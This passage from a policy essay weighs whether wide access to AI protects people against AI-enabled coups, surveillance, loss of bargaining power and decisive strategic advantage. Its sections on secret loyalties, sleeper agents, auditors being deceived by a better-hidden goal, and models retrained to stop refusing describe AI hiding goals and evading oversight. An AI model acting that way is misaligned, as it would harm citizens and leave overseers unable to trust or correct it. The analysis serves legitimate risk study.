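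A tool for finding flaws works equally well for attackers and defenders. But attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas defenders have to go through all the steps of fixing it. Giving everyone the same tool on the same day could therefore help attackers more at first, even if defenders gained more over several years.

Which effect is larger depends on what is holding defenders back. Wider access to flaw-finding AI would help them a great deal if they can't find their flaws, but it would mostly add to their backlog if they already know about thousands they haven't fixed. Fixing is more likely to be the bottleneck for shared software that selected partners have already searched. Finding flaws may be the bottleneck for small organisations with their own systems, since nobody has searched those systems for them.

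Withholding a model also protects the public for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so if a closed model were withheld for a year, attackers would have an open-weight equivalent for part of that year, while law-abiding defenders without special access would have nothing better. A short delay makes more sense than a long one if defenders fix more flaws during it.

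The dispute over cryptography research involves similar reasoning. Soghoian expects foreign companies to carry out whatever research Americans can't, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also warn that controls on research would harm national security. The companies have an interest in avoiding new rules, but OpenAI's quick replication of Anthropic's result supports their argument that others can make the same discoveries.

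The argument for publishing everything is weaker, because a company can keep looking for weaknesses, tell the people who have to repair them, and still withhold a working method of exploiting them until most users are safe. The risk is that the few who know the method use it in the meantime. Such use would be harder to hide if companies had to inform several bodies with different interests, such as a civilian standards agency and an allied government as well as the NSA, but thieves would then have more places to steal the method from.

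Restricting access also leaves the best tools with the companies and agencies that people worried about domination fear most. Wide access to models a few months old would reduce that imbalance but not remove it, because the leader would still have the newer model and know about flaws that only that model could find.

Most people will never run their own security model, whichever policy is adopted. They benefit from defensive AI when their phone or browser installs a fix automatically, and when the services they use switch to stronger encryption. These changes can protect people who have no AI from an attacker who has the best AI. But users have to trust whoever writes and signs the updates, because a company that can repair a billion devices overnight could use the same channel to install backdoors in them.

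## Seizing and holding power with fewer human helpers

Stolen secrets, money and hidden access to computers can help a small group, but running a country also requires guarding the palace, arresting opponents, collecting taxes and keeping the power stations working. So far those jobs have taken large numbers of people, any of whom can refuse. If AI did the jobs instead, a few people might take and hold power with hardly any helpers, however soon the public got similar AI.

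### Why small groups have needed many others

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police, civil servants, business leaders and state media to follow orders. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, calls these groups "pillars of support" and gives the example of the police in Serbia in 2000. After Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election, a crowd gathered outside parliament, and police who were ordered to fire pretended not to hear. Activists who heard the order on stolen walkie-talkies saw that nobody obeyed and declared victory, and Milošević resigned.

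Seizing power takes fewer people than ruling, but still takes some. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide record of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting leader. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* covers coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, including a close study of seven in Ghana. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing, rather than as a battle won by the better-armed side or an election won by the more popular one. Plotters win by persuading soldiers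 that nearly the whole military already supports them, for example by seizing the main radio station. According to War on the Rocks, even a false announcement of victory can bring about that victory. Generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have more control over what the army hears.

Public opinion seems to matter less. Africa had eleven coups between 2020 and 2025, according to Yekple and Mitkov (2026), although about two-thirds of Africans prefer democracy to other kinds of government. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a struggle among elites in which only weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power count, so a crowd of supporters adds nothing. Capozza estimates that about half of coups succeed. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, 85% succeed when nobody threatens force, but less than 40%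 do when more than 1,000 people are killed. Bloodless coups probably do well because the security forces have already agreed among themselves.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions whether expectations matter most, arguing that in one of Singh's own examples, soldiers' loyalty outweighed the plotters' messages. AI could affect both expectations and loyalty. Forged messages could mislead soldiers about what the rest of the army was doing, and machines that always obeyed could not be persuaded to switch sides.

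Every extra conspirator is someone who might talk. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of reporting the plot. With 10 conspirators, there is an 82% chance that nobody reports it. With 50 the chance is 36%, and with 200 it is under 2%. The 2% is invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but a plot is much less likely to be reported if AI can replace most of the helpers.

### The record of mass resistance

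People can also refuse to cooperate with a ruler who is already in power. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports on 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. In 325 of them, people relied overwhelmingly on protests, strikes and other nonviolent methods. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. These are the results for the 565 campaigns that had ended:

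| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones even after taking account of the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it responded, which suggests that their advantage didn't come simply from facing weaker governments. They probably did better because they attract more people from more parts of society, which makes it easier to win over some of the police, officials and business owners the ruler needs.

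This advantage has lasted, but both kinds of campaign now fail more often. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded as much as 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time from 2010 to 2019, when violent ones succeeded only 8% of the time. Harvard's Ash Center says on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. It doesn't explain how it counted them, so its figure may cover different movements as well as different years.

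In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak. Since 2010, the average has been 1.3%. Movements had also come to rely too much on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than a general strike does.

By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on the explanation that governments had learned how to defeat protest movements. They train soldiers to see protesters as foreign agents, pay off the ruler's inner circle, purge people they suspect of disloyalty, and divide the security forces so that one unit's defection doesn't lead the others to defect. AI has helped governments more with propaganda, selective repression and dividing their opponents than with preventing defections. An automated police force or army would change that, because a ruler who commanded one would have far fewer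 people to train, pay or purge.

### Three ways AI could replace human supporters

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three dangers from such AI.

#### AI workers loyal to a leader

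A head of state, general or company director could replace staff with AI that obeys one person. This could happen openly and for ordinary reasons. Suppose tensions with a rival country are rising and an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants them to follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the president and the law, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

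A group could stage a coup with robots making up only part of the army. According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough in past coups when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. Loyal AI in civilian offices could also help a leader take power gradually, for example by prosecuting only the leader's opponents or by replacing the staff of an electoral commission.

#### Secret loyalties

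A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system would seem to work for its owner until that person or group needed it.

Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI companies. If obedient AI had replaced a company's human researchers, the chief executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models could do the same to their successors. Eventually an army might buy drones designed by a secretly loyal model and find nothing wrong in careful tests, because the drones would behave normally until the executive ordered a coup.

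In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to build a hidden goal into a well-known model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations. The danger grows as AI takes over the work of building AI, because fewer employees see what goes into each model.

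#### Exclusive access to powerful abilities

A few people might also have much better AI than anyone else. They could use it to hack an army's robots, design weapons and build them secretly in automated factories, or plan an ordinary coup or election campaign with better advice than their opponents had.

The group could be far smaller than the company or government that owned the AI. Executives could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, saying it would speed up their work, and officials could demand one citing national security. Other employees might not know how capable it was.

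These dangers reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an expert AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature. A company with the best AI could hide a loyalty that auditors with weaker AI would miss.

Some of the abilities Forethought describes are much closer to existing than others. In 2025, it wrote that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could break into a well-protected simulated network by itself. But a simulated office network is very different from a military command system, and a hacker can take over an army's robots only if the army has them.

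### What a short wait for similar AI would change

If the public gets similar AI within a few months, exclusive access becomes less dangerous, but the other two dangers hardly change:

| Danger | What the group needs | Effect of a short public lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to a leader | Control of the machines that armies and officials use | Very little |
| Secret loyalties | Influence over how developers train a model | Auditors get better tools, but perhaps after the model is in use |
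| Exclusive access | Much better AI than everyone else | Large, if the takeover takes longer than the lag |

A head of state with an obedient automated army doesn't need better AI than the public has. Suppose a president's armed drones run on a two-year-old model, while protesters have much newer AI on their phones. The newer AI helps them plan a march and write legal complaints, but the drones only have to recognise people and follow orders, which the old model does well enough. In Serbia, the crowd won because the police didn't fire, and better AI on the protesters' phones would not have stopped armed drones from firing.

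Wide release could even make the problem of secret loyalties worse. Companies often build on models published by others, so a hidden loyalty in a popular open-weight model might spread to other companies' products. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine the model, but they can't simply read its goals from a list of numbers.

The argument that diffusion protects the public is much stronger when the threat is one group's exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought itself thinks a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same abilities, because different groups could keep each other in check. For example, a company planning to win power over several years through better political advice would soon face opponents with advice almost as good. But if the company could hack an army within a week, similar AI arriving four months later would be too late to help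 its opponents. Developers are also most likely to withhold the abilities that would be most useful in a coup, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

### Whether wider access helps citizens or plotters more

Supporters of diffusion can reply that if rivals, journalists and citizens have good AI, they can discover a coup plot earlier and organise against it.

In 2018 a group in Russia wrote one such tool, an algorithm to search what Chenoweth estimates may have been millions of hours of footage from cameras in polling stations. It learned how people normally put a ballot into a box and flagged motions that looked different. The group found hundreds of cases of people stuffing boxes with ballots marked in advance. Chenoweth suggests that political movements could also use AI to work out which of a ruler's supporters might defect, find signs of infiltration, and draft legal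 documents that record abuses.

But catching fraud doesn't make a government step down. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a workshop where activists, researchers and technologists agreed that AI can't replace the personal relationships that hold a movement together. Some feared that relying on AI could weaken those relationships. The participants also thought that authoritarian governments had adopted AI early and were already benefiting, while movements risked falling further behind.

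The opposite worry is that wide access would let smaller groups attempt a coup. A colonel who once needed a team of hackers, planners and propagandists might manage with a few trusted officers and a downloaded model. The model could help them find weak points in the army's communications or forge a general's voice announcing that the government had fallen. Fewer people could give the plot away because fewer would know about it.

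AI may help coup plotters more than protesters. Coup leaders are short of helpers they can trust, and AI can do some of those helpers' work. A mass movement needs people to turn up, strike or refuse orders. AI can save the movement's organisers time, but it can't take those people's place.

But the colonel's opponents would have AI too. Loyal officers could use it to check whether a broadcast was real or to warn other units quickly. If forgeries became common, soldiers might stop believing any announcement, which would make it harder for plotters to convince them that the coup had already succeeded, or for the government to convince them that it was still in charge.

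Wide access therefore probably protects people better against a company or agency with secret AI abilities than against plotters who already command troops. A colonel planning a coup still needs armed soldiers, which no AI model can provide. But if the army has replaced those soldiers with machines, the colonel may need only the passwords that control them.

### Surveillance and protest

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can weaken resistance comes from facial recognition in China. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), who compared local governments' purchasing records with records of protests and other unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest.

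It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced protest. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

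The study is good evidence that buying facial recognition helped governments, though the places that bought it may have strengthened their police in other ways at the same time. It also measured only visible unrest, and people who stay at home because a camera might identify them may be as angry as before.

Moscow authorities reportedly used a large facial-recognition network to track and detain people who had joined protests against Vladimir Putin, according to *Closing the Gap* (2025), a guide from the activist-training organisation CANVAS. Detaining people one by one after a protest also spares officers the decision Milošević's police faced about whether to shoot into a crowd.

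None of this required frontier AI, and newer language models could extend it to what people write. Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 10 million people every day. If an officer needs ten minutes per person, the government would need about 208,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Many of them would have friends or relatives among the people they were watching, and some would leak what they saw. If each person's messages come to 5,000 tokens, an AI would have to read 50 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $50,000 a day.

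The government wouldn't need a better model than its citizens have. It could download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers, where no foreign company could cut it off. It would need access to the messages, which phone companies and online services can provide but ordinary citizens can't get. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, so cheap AI labour could make existing laws far more intrusive.

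### Losing bargaining power as workers and taxpayers

People could also lose power slowly, without a coup. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, starts from the idea that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. They also needed healthy, educated workers, so they had reasons to support schools and public healthcare.

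Carvalho then supposes that AI and robots can do nearly all work, including the mental work that people moved into after earlier machines replaced manual labour. Owners would no longer need workers, so a strike would do them little harm. Rich families might stop using markets. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots that would grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would sell nothing and employ nobody, so the government would have little to tax. Carvalho fears that elites would have no reason to keep paying for schools, pensions or a basic income for everyone else.

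*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. It adds that as AI replaces people in one area, people become less able to correct problems in the others, even if nobody plans to take power from them. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil can neglect its people because it doesn't depend on their work for income. Forethought expects that large tax revenues from AI companies could have a similar effect.

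People have more bargaining power when their government depends on taxing their work and spending. Suppose those taxes provide 80% of its revenue, and a general strike stops half of that activity. The government loses 40% of its revenue. If it instead gets 80% from AI companies that the strike doesn't affect, and only 20% from people's work and spending, it loses 10%.

Giving everyone similar AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Carvalho says that how easily rivals can catch up affects the danger of a few AI companies controlling the economy, but not the danger of democratic institutions breaking down. Cheap AI could make workers easier to replace, since every employer could afford it. Workers could run the same model at home, but competition among millions of them would push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computing. People would gain more from owning a share of the computers,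 robots and land than from having the model.

Things might not go this far. Earlier waves of automation created new jobs, and people may keep an advantage in some kinds of work for a long time. If AI could do everything except repair power lines, the workers who repaired them could still shut down the economy. But only that small group would have this leverage, and most people would have none.

Democracies also look after people whose labour they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, but governments pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. Where elections are free, citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share the money. The argument is therefore more worrying for countries where votes already count for little, or where AI helps the government manipulate elections.

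Wide access to AI could help here too. People with good AI advisers might recognise the danger early and vote for protections while elections still worked. They would have to act before they lost their other sources of power, because recognising the danger would not by itself give them the means to stop it.

Carvalho calls this outcome a "tail risk", meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible. Nobody can test the argument directly, because no country has ever run without human labour. Carvalho recommends stronger competition policy, national AI systems outside the United States, and choosing some legislators by lottery. Money and AI-written propaganda can't help anyone win a lottery, but legislators chosen this way could still come to depend on AI advisers that someone else controls.

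### Safeguards and how they could fail

Forethought proposes many safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Four of them aim to restore some of the checks that human helpers used to provide.

#### Models that refuse to help

Developers could train models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The models would then refuse, as the Serbian police did. Models should also refuse to put secret loyalties into other models.

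Such a rule is hard to write clearly. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each say that the other is breaking the law, and a model may have too little information to determine which is right. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless, such as studying army communications or drafting an emergency decree. Forethought therefore recommends keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns across many conversations.

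Machines also differ from soldiers in how they refuse orders. An argument for firing on a crowd might persuade some of 1,000 soldiers and not others, but if 1,000 robots run the same model, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade them all. Anyone who has the model's weights and can retrain it can also train it not to refuse.

One of Forethought's more tentative suggestions, which avoids some of these problems, is that governments could ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers. A leader would then still need people to carry out the violence. The rule would fail if the army had too few human soldiers left, or if the leader could change the machines' instructions.

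#### Audits for hidden loyalties

Auditors could look for a secret loyalty before anyone uses a model for important work. Researchers at Anthropic (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The result supports Forethought's advice to give auditors full access, including to the training code and its history. But researchers had planted the hidden goal in this experiment for practice. A company with better AI than its auditors might hide a loyalty more carefully, and if the auditors used that company's AI, the AI could deceive them.

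Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If the weights change later, they will no longer match it. This would reveal tampering with a finished model, but not loyalty built in during training.

#### Several suppliers

An army that buys AI from several developers doesn't have to trust any one of them completely, because if one developer's robots joined a coup, the other developers' robots could resist.

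How much an army gains from using several suppliers depends on how many of its robots a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having secretly loyal models. An army with one supplier then has a 10% chance of being entirely compromised. If it divides its force equally among three independent suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 3%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. Using three suppliers is therefore safer if a coup needs most of the army, but riskier if a third of it would be enough. The army gains from having more suppliers only if the rest of its forces can stop any one supplier's robots.

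The suppliers must also be independent. If all three used the same company's AI to design their robots, one secret loyalty or security flaw could affect the whole army.

#### Shared access to capabilities

Forethought recommends releasing most AI abilities to the public, including help with strategy and planning. It wants developers to share more dangerous ones, such as advanced hacking, with several independent groups, including auditors, legislators from all the major parties and, in some cases, allied governments. That would reduce the advantage of a president or chief executive and make secret preparations easier to notice.

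Sharing AI models more widely gives thieves more targets, which is one reason to limit the most dangerous abilities to trusted groups. But whoever chooses those groups can leave out opponents, and the White House has already blocked one expansion of access to Mythos Preview. Equal access to a model also helps a legislature much less if it can afford to run only 10 copies while the president can run 100,000.

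#### Leaders who remove the safeguards

A determined leader could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought thinks they would still help, because some people would seize power only if it were easy. A president can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and companies, legislators and officers who benefit from a protection may defend it.

That defence depends on people who still have some power to refuse. Limits on robot soldiers will be easier to agree on while generals still need human soldiers, and so will audits while AI companies still need human engineers who could resign or speak out.

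## Whether a temporary lead can become permanent rule

A group with better AI than everyone else could gain lasting control in two ways. It could take power before its opponents caught up, then keep it by means that don't depend on better AI, such as an obedient army. Or it could keep extending its lead faster than the others could close it.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls the time a group would need to take power its "breakout time". Could a rogue employee take power after a few hours in charge of a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or a military coup after a few days? *The polarity problem* considers a similar test for AI systems that seek power for themselves, comparing how quickly the first one gains power with how soon rivals appear. Nobody knows the breakout time for any real group, but invented numbers can show what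 it depends on.

### A steady lead, a widening lead and a lead used against followers

Suppose a group gets every new AI ability four months before everyone else. It stays ahead indefinitely, but it has each ability to itself for only four months. Suppose also that taking power would take a year without AI, with ten months of planning, programming and gathering information, and two months of waiting for deliveries, meetings and troop movements. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole plan takes three months, and the group finishes a month before others get similar AI. But if each part would take six months without AI, the plan takes 6.6 months with it, and opponents get similar AI before the group finishes. Even infinitely fast AI would not prevent this, because the waiting alone takes six months.

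A lead of the same length can also become more valuable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI project that takes nine months to go from roughly human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead of a rival on the same schedule, it would reach superintelligence three months before the rival's AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. With a four-month lead, that margin would shrink to one month. With a two-month lead, which is about the gap between the top closed developers, the rival's AI would already have been doing most of that work for a month when the leader reached superintelligence.

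In all these versions, a follower that starts four months behind still reaches superintelligence four months after the leader. This delay grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does. If a leader started four months ahead and then worked four times as fast as the follower, after half a year it would be 22 months ahead at the follower's pace.

A group could also use its four-month lead to slow everyone else down. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a company might do this by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for rules that favour it, or sabotaging its rivals with cyberattacks. If followers then progress at half their normal speed, they need eight months instead of four to match the group's current AI. At a tenth of normal speed they need 40 months, and if they stop altogether, they never match it.

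Slowing rivals takes much less power than ruling them, so it is the most plausible way for a short lead to become a long one. But the group has to slow all its rivals. A group that controlled one government could hold back domestic competitors, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and still face foreign ones.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom says that a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world completely. The project might choose not to use that advantage. If it did use it, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-maker, which could in principle be a democracy or a tyranny. A group could rule its own country with far less than a decisive strategic advantage.

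To estimate how far apart rival projects might be, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union first had six technologies that both considered strategically important:

| Technology | First | Approximate lag of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
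| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Half of these lags were no longer than the lag of today's open-weight models, and the other half were at least nine times as long. None of them led to world domination, not even the five-year lag.

Bostrom argues that AI could be different because of how quickly it might improve. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, a project with even a one-month lead would finish the transition before its nearest rival began. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

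The 1991 Gulf War gives a rough idea of how fast technology would have to advance for a lead of a few months to decide a war. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, cites the war to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. For a four-month lead to matter as much, technology would have to advance 60 to 90 times as fast as it did then. The American-led coalition easily drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but it left Saddam Hussein in power. Ruling Iraq would have required an occupation, as the United States found after 2003.

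### The atomic monopoly of 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet built. That lead lasted about twelve times as long as the average open-weight lag.

The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. Declassified US figures give a stockpile of 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so it got most of them only as the monopoly was ending. Most of the early bombs had a force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, and bombers had to carry them because long-range missiles did not yet exist.

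In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, readers argued about whether the American nuclear monopoly could have brought world domination. One thought the United States could have managed it by attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the country was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defences and had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This reader thought losing a few more cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

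American leaders also had reasons not to try. They would have had to kill huge numbers of people in a country that had just been their ally, and they had a real chance of failing. They also didn't know how long their monopoly would last. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A group with a lead in AI might also overestimate how much time it has, although an overconfident group could instead act too early.

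The atomic monopoly's failure to produce an empire doesn't show that an AI monopoly would fail too, because AI differs from the bomb in several ways. AI might be able to help govern a city by doing the work of police and officials, while a bomb can only destroy one. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, but a developer with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a model in a day. AI might also greatly speed up the invention of better AI, whereas having bombs didn't make it much faster to invent better ones.

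The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country can lead in one technology without having everything else it needs to rule. The United States also had a huge economy and a large air force, but four years as the only country with the bomb were not enough for it to dominate the world. KatjaGrace adds that even if the country could have done so, any small group within it would have struggled to. The scientists who understood the bomb didn't command the bombers, and the president, who did, faced an election in 1948.

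Nuclear weapons now also limit what a leader in AI could do abroad. A country whose AI is years out of date can still threaten to destroy the leader's cities, unless the leader can use its AI to disable that country's missiles first. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains a debate over whether very advanced AI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power in more hands. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, treats deterrence as only one part of national power, alongside a state's resources and its ability to understand and adapt to events. Even a nuclear deterrent that prevents foreign conquest doesn't protect citizens from their own government.

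The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best historical example on the other side. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. In the same discussion, other readers pointed out that the Spaniards also brought diseases that local people had no immunity to, took rulers hostage and won over many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI trying to take over would look for allies too. Spanish rule in Mexico lasted three centuries, long after steel and gunpowder had stopped being a Spanish advantage there. Once the conquerors controlled the land, the courts and the army, they no longer needed better weapons than everyone else to stay in power.

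### Growing faster than everyone else

A leader might not need to attack anyone if its economy outgrew all the others. Whether an economy's relative lead grows over time depends on the kind of growth. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between them never changes, so one that is twice as large as its rival stays twice as large.

Forethought examines what would happen if growth sped up as economies got bigger. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all work, it could spend its income on more of them, which would produce more income and so pay for more again. The article, by Tom Davidson, describes this with a formula in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant:

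Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. The table uses a leader of size 2, a follower of size 1 and a k of 0.05, so that they start by growing at 10% and 5% a year:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.5 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it must stop being accurate before then. Until it does, the follower stays exactly ten years behind the leader. The follower reaches size 4 in year 15, but by then the leader is too far ahead to catch.

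Kokotajlo encountered this difference between time and size after publishing the AI Impacts post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The post responded to people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with progress spread among too many competitors for any one to dominate. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate during the Industrial Revolution. If AI progressed 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

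In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew part of the argument. If two identical cars accelerate from the same spot three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Most of a leader's progress also comes from shared ideas, which help its rivals equally. A company with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead if its field finds 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the field finds 1,000. To keep the same lead in time as the field speeds up, the company has to make more and more discoveries and keep them secret. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead is hard to preserve when progress is widely shared, but that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start might still keep its lead.

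One country's relative lead in income over another can grow for a very long time. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution because of this kind of divergence, and describes a plan for American dominance that relies partly on exporting technology.

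#### Trade, supply chains and copying

However, exports are one of the main reasons a leader might fail to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if growth is accelerating, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought argues that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take the US to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

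No country makes everything it needs. Chips depend on machines and materials from several continents, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent whole industries. But if the end of trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its economy grew fast enough, it could quickly make up the loss. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

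The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Other countries also have most of the world's workers and factories. An American AI company would make a lot of money by showing a German manufacturer how to build better robots, but the robots and the factory would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had already taken over the government might make that effort.

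A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks leaks would matter less than Davidson expects, because when AI does all the sensitive research, no human employees know the secrets and spies have nobody to recruit. The reader thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start in AI that improves itself ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But its rivals would have strong reasons to do both.

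#### One company against the world

For a single company, a few months would almost certainly be too short. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months, with $512 trillion. To do this within a four-month lead, it would have to double its capital every two weeks. Davidson estimated that such capital would at first double about once a year, and at that rate overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years. In a later note, Davidson considered faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have far more capable AI by the time it started building.

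The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation in the discussion hosted by KatjaGrace. A team with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive would produce $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano thought a company that grew so rich would be more likely to have its assets seized than to conquer anyone. Another participant objected that the company wouldn't need half the world's output if it could control the armies. That would mean seizing power within existing states, which takes far less wealth than outgrowing them.

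Growth could also make a temporary lead permanent if the leader claimed something that nobody else could get later. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. According to Forethought, a country that was far ahead when collecting the rest became practical could take most of it, and would keep it even after others had the same technology. No one can do this today, and doing it would take much more than a few months' lead in language models.

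### When institutions adopt AI slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. This is a reason to think that a lead of a few months would usually end before the group could use it.

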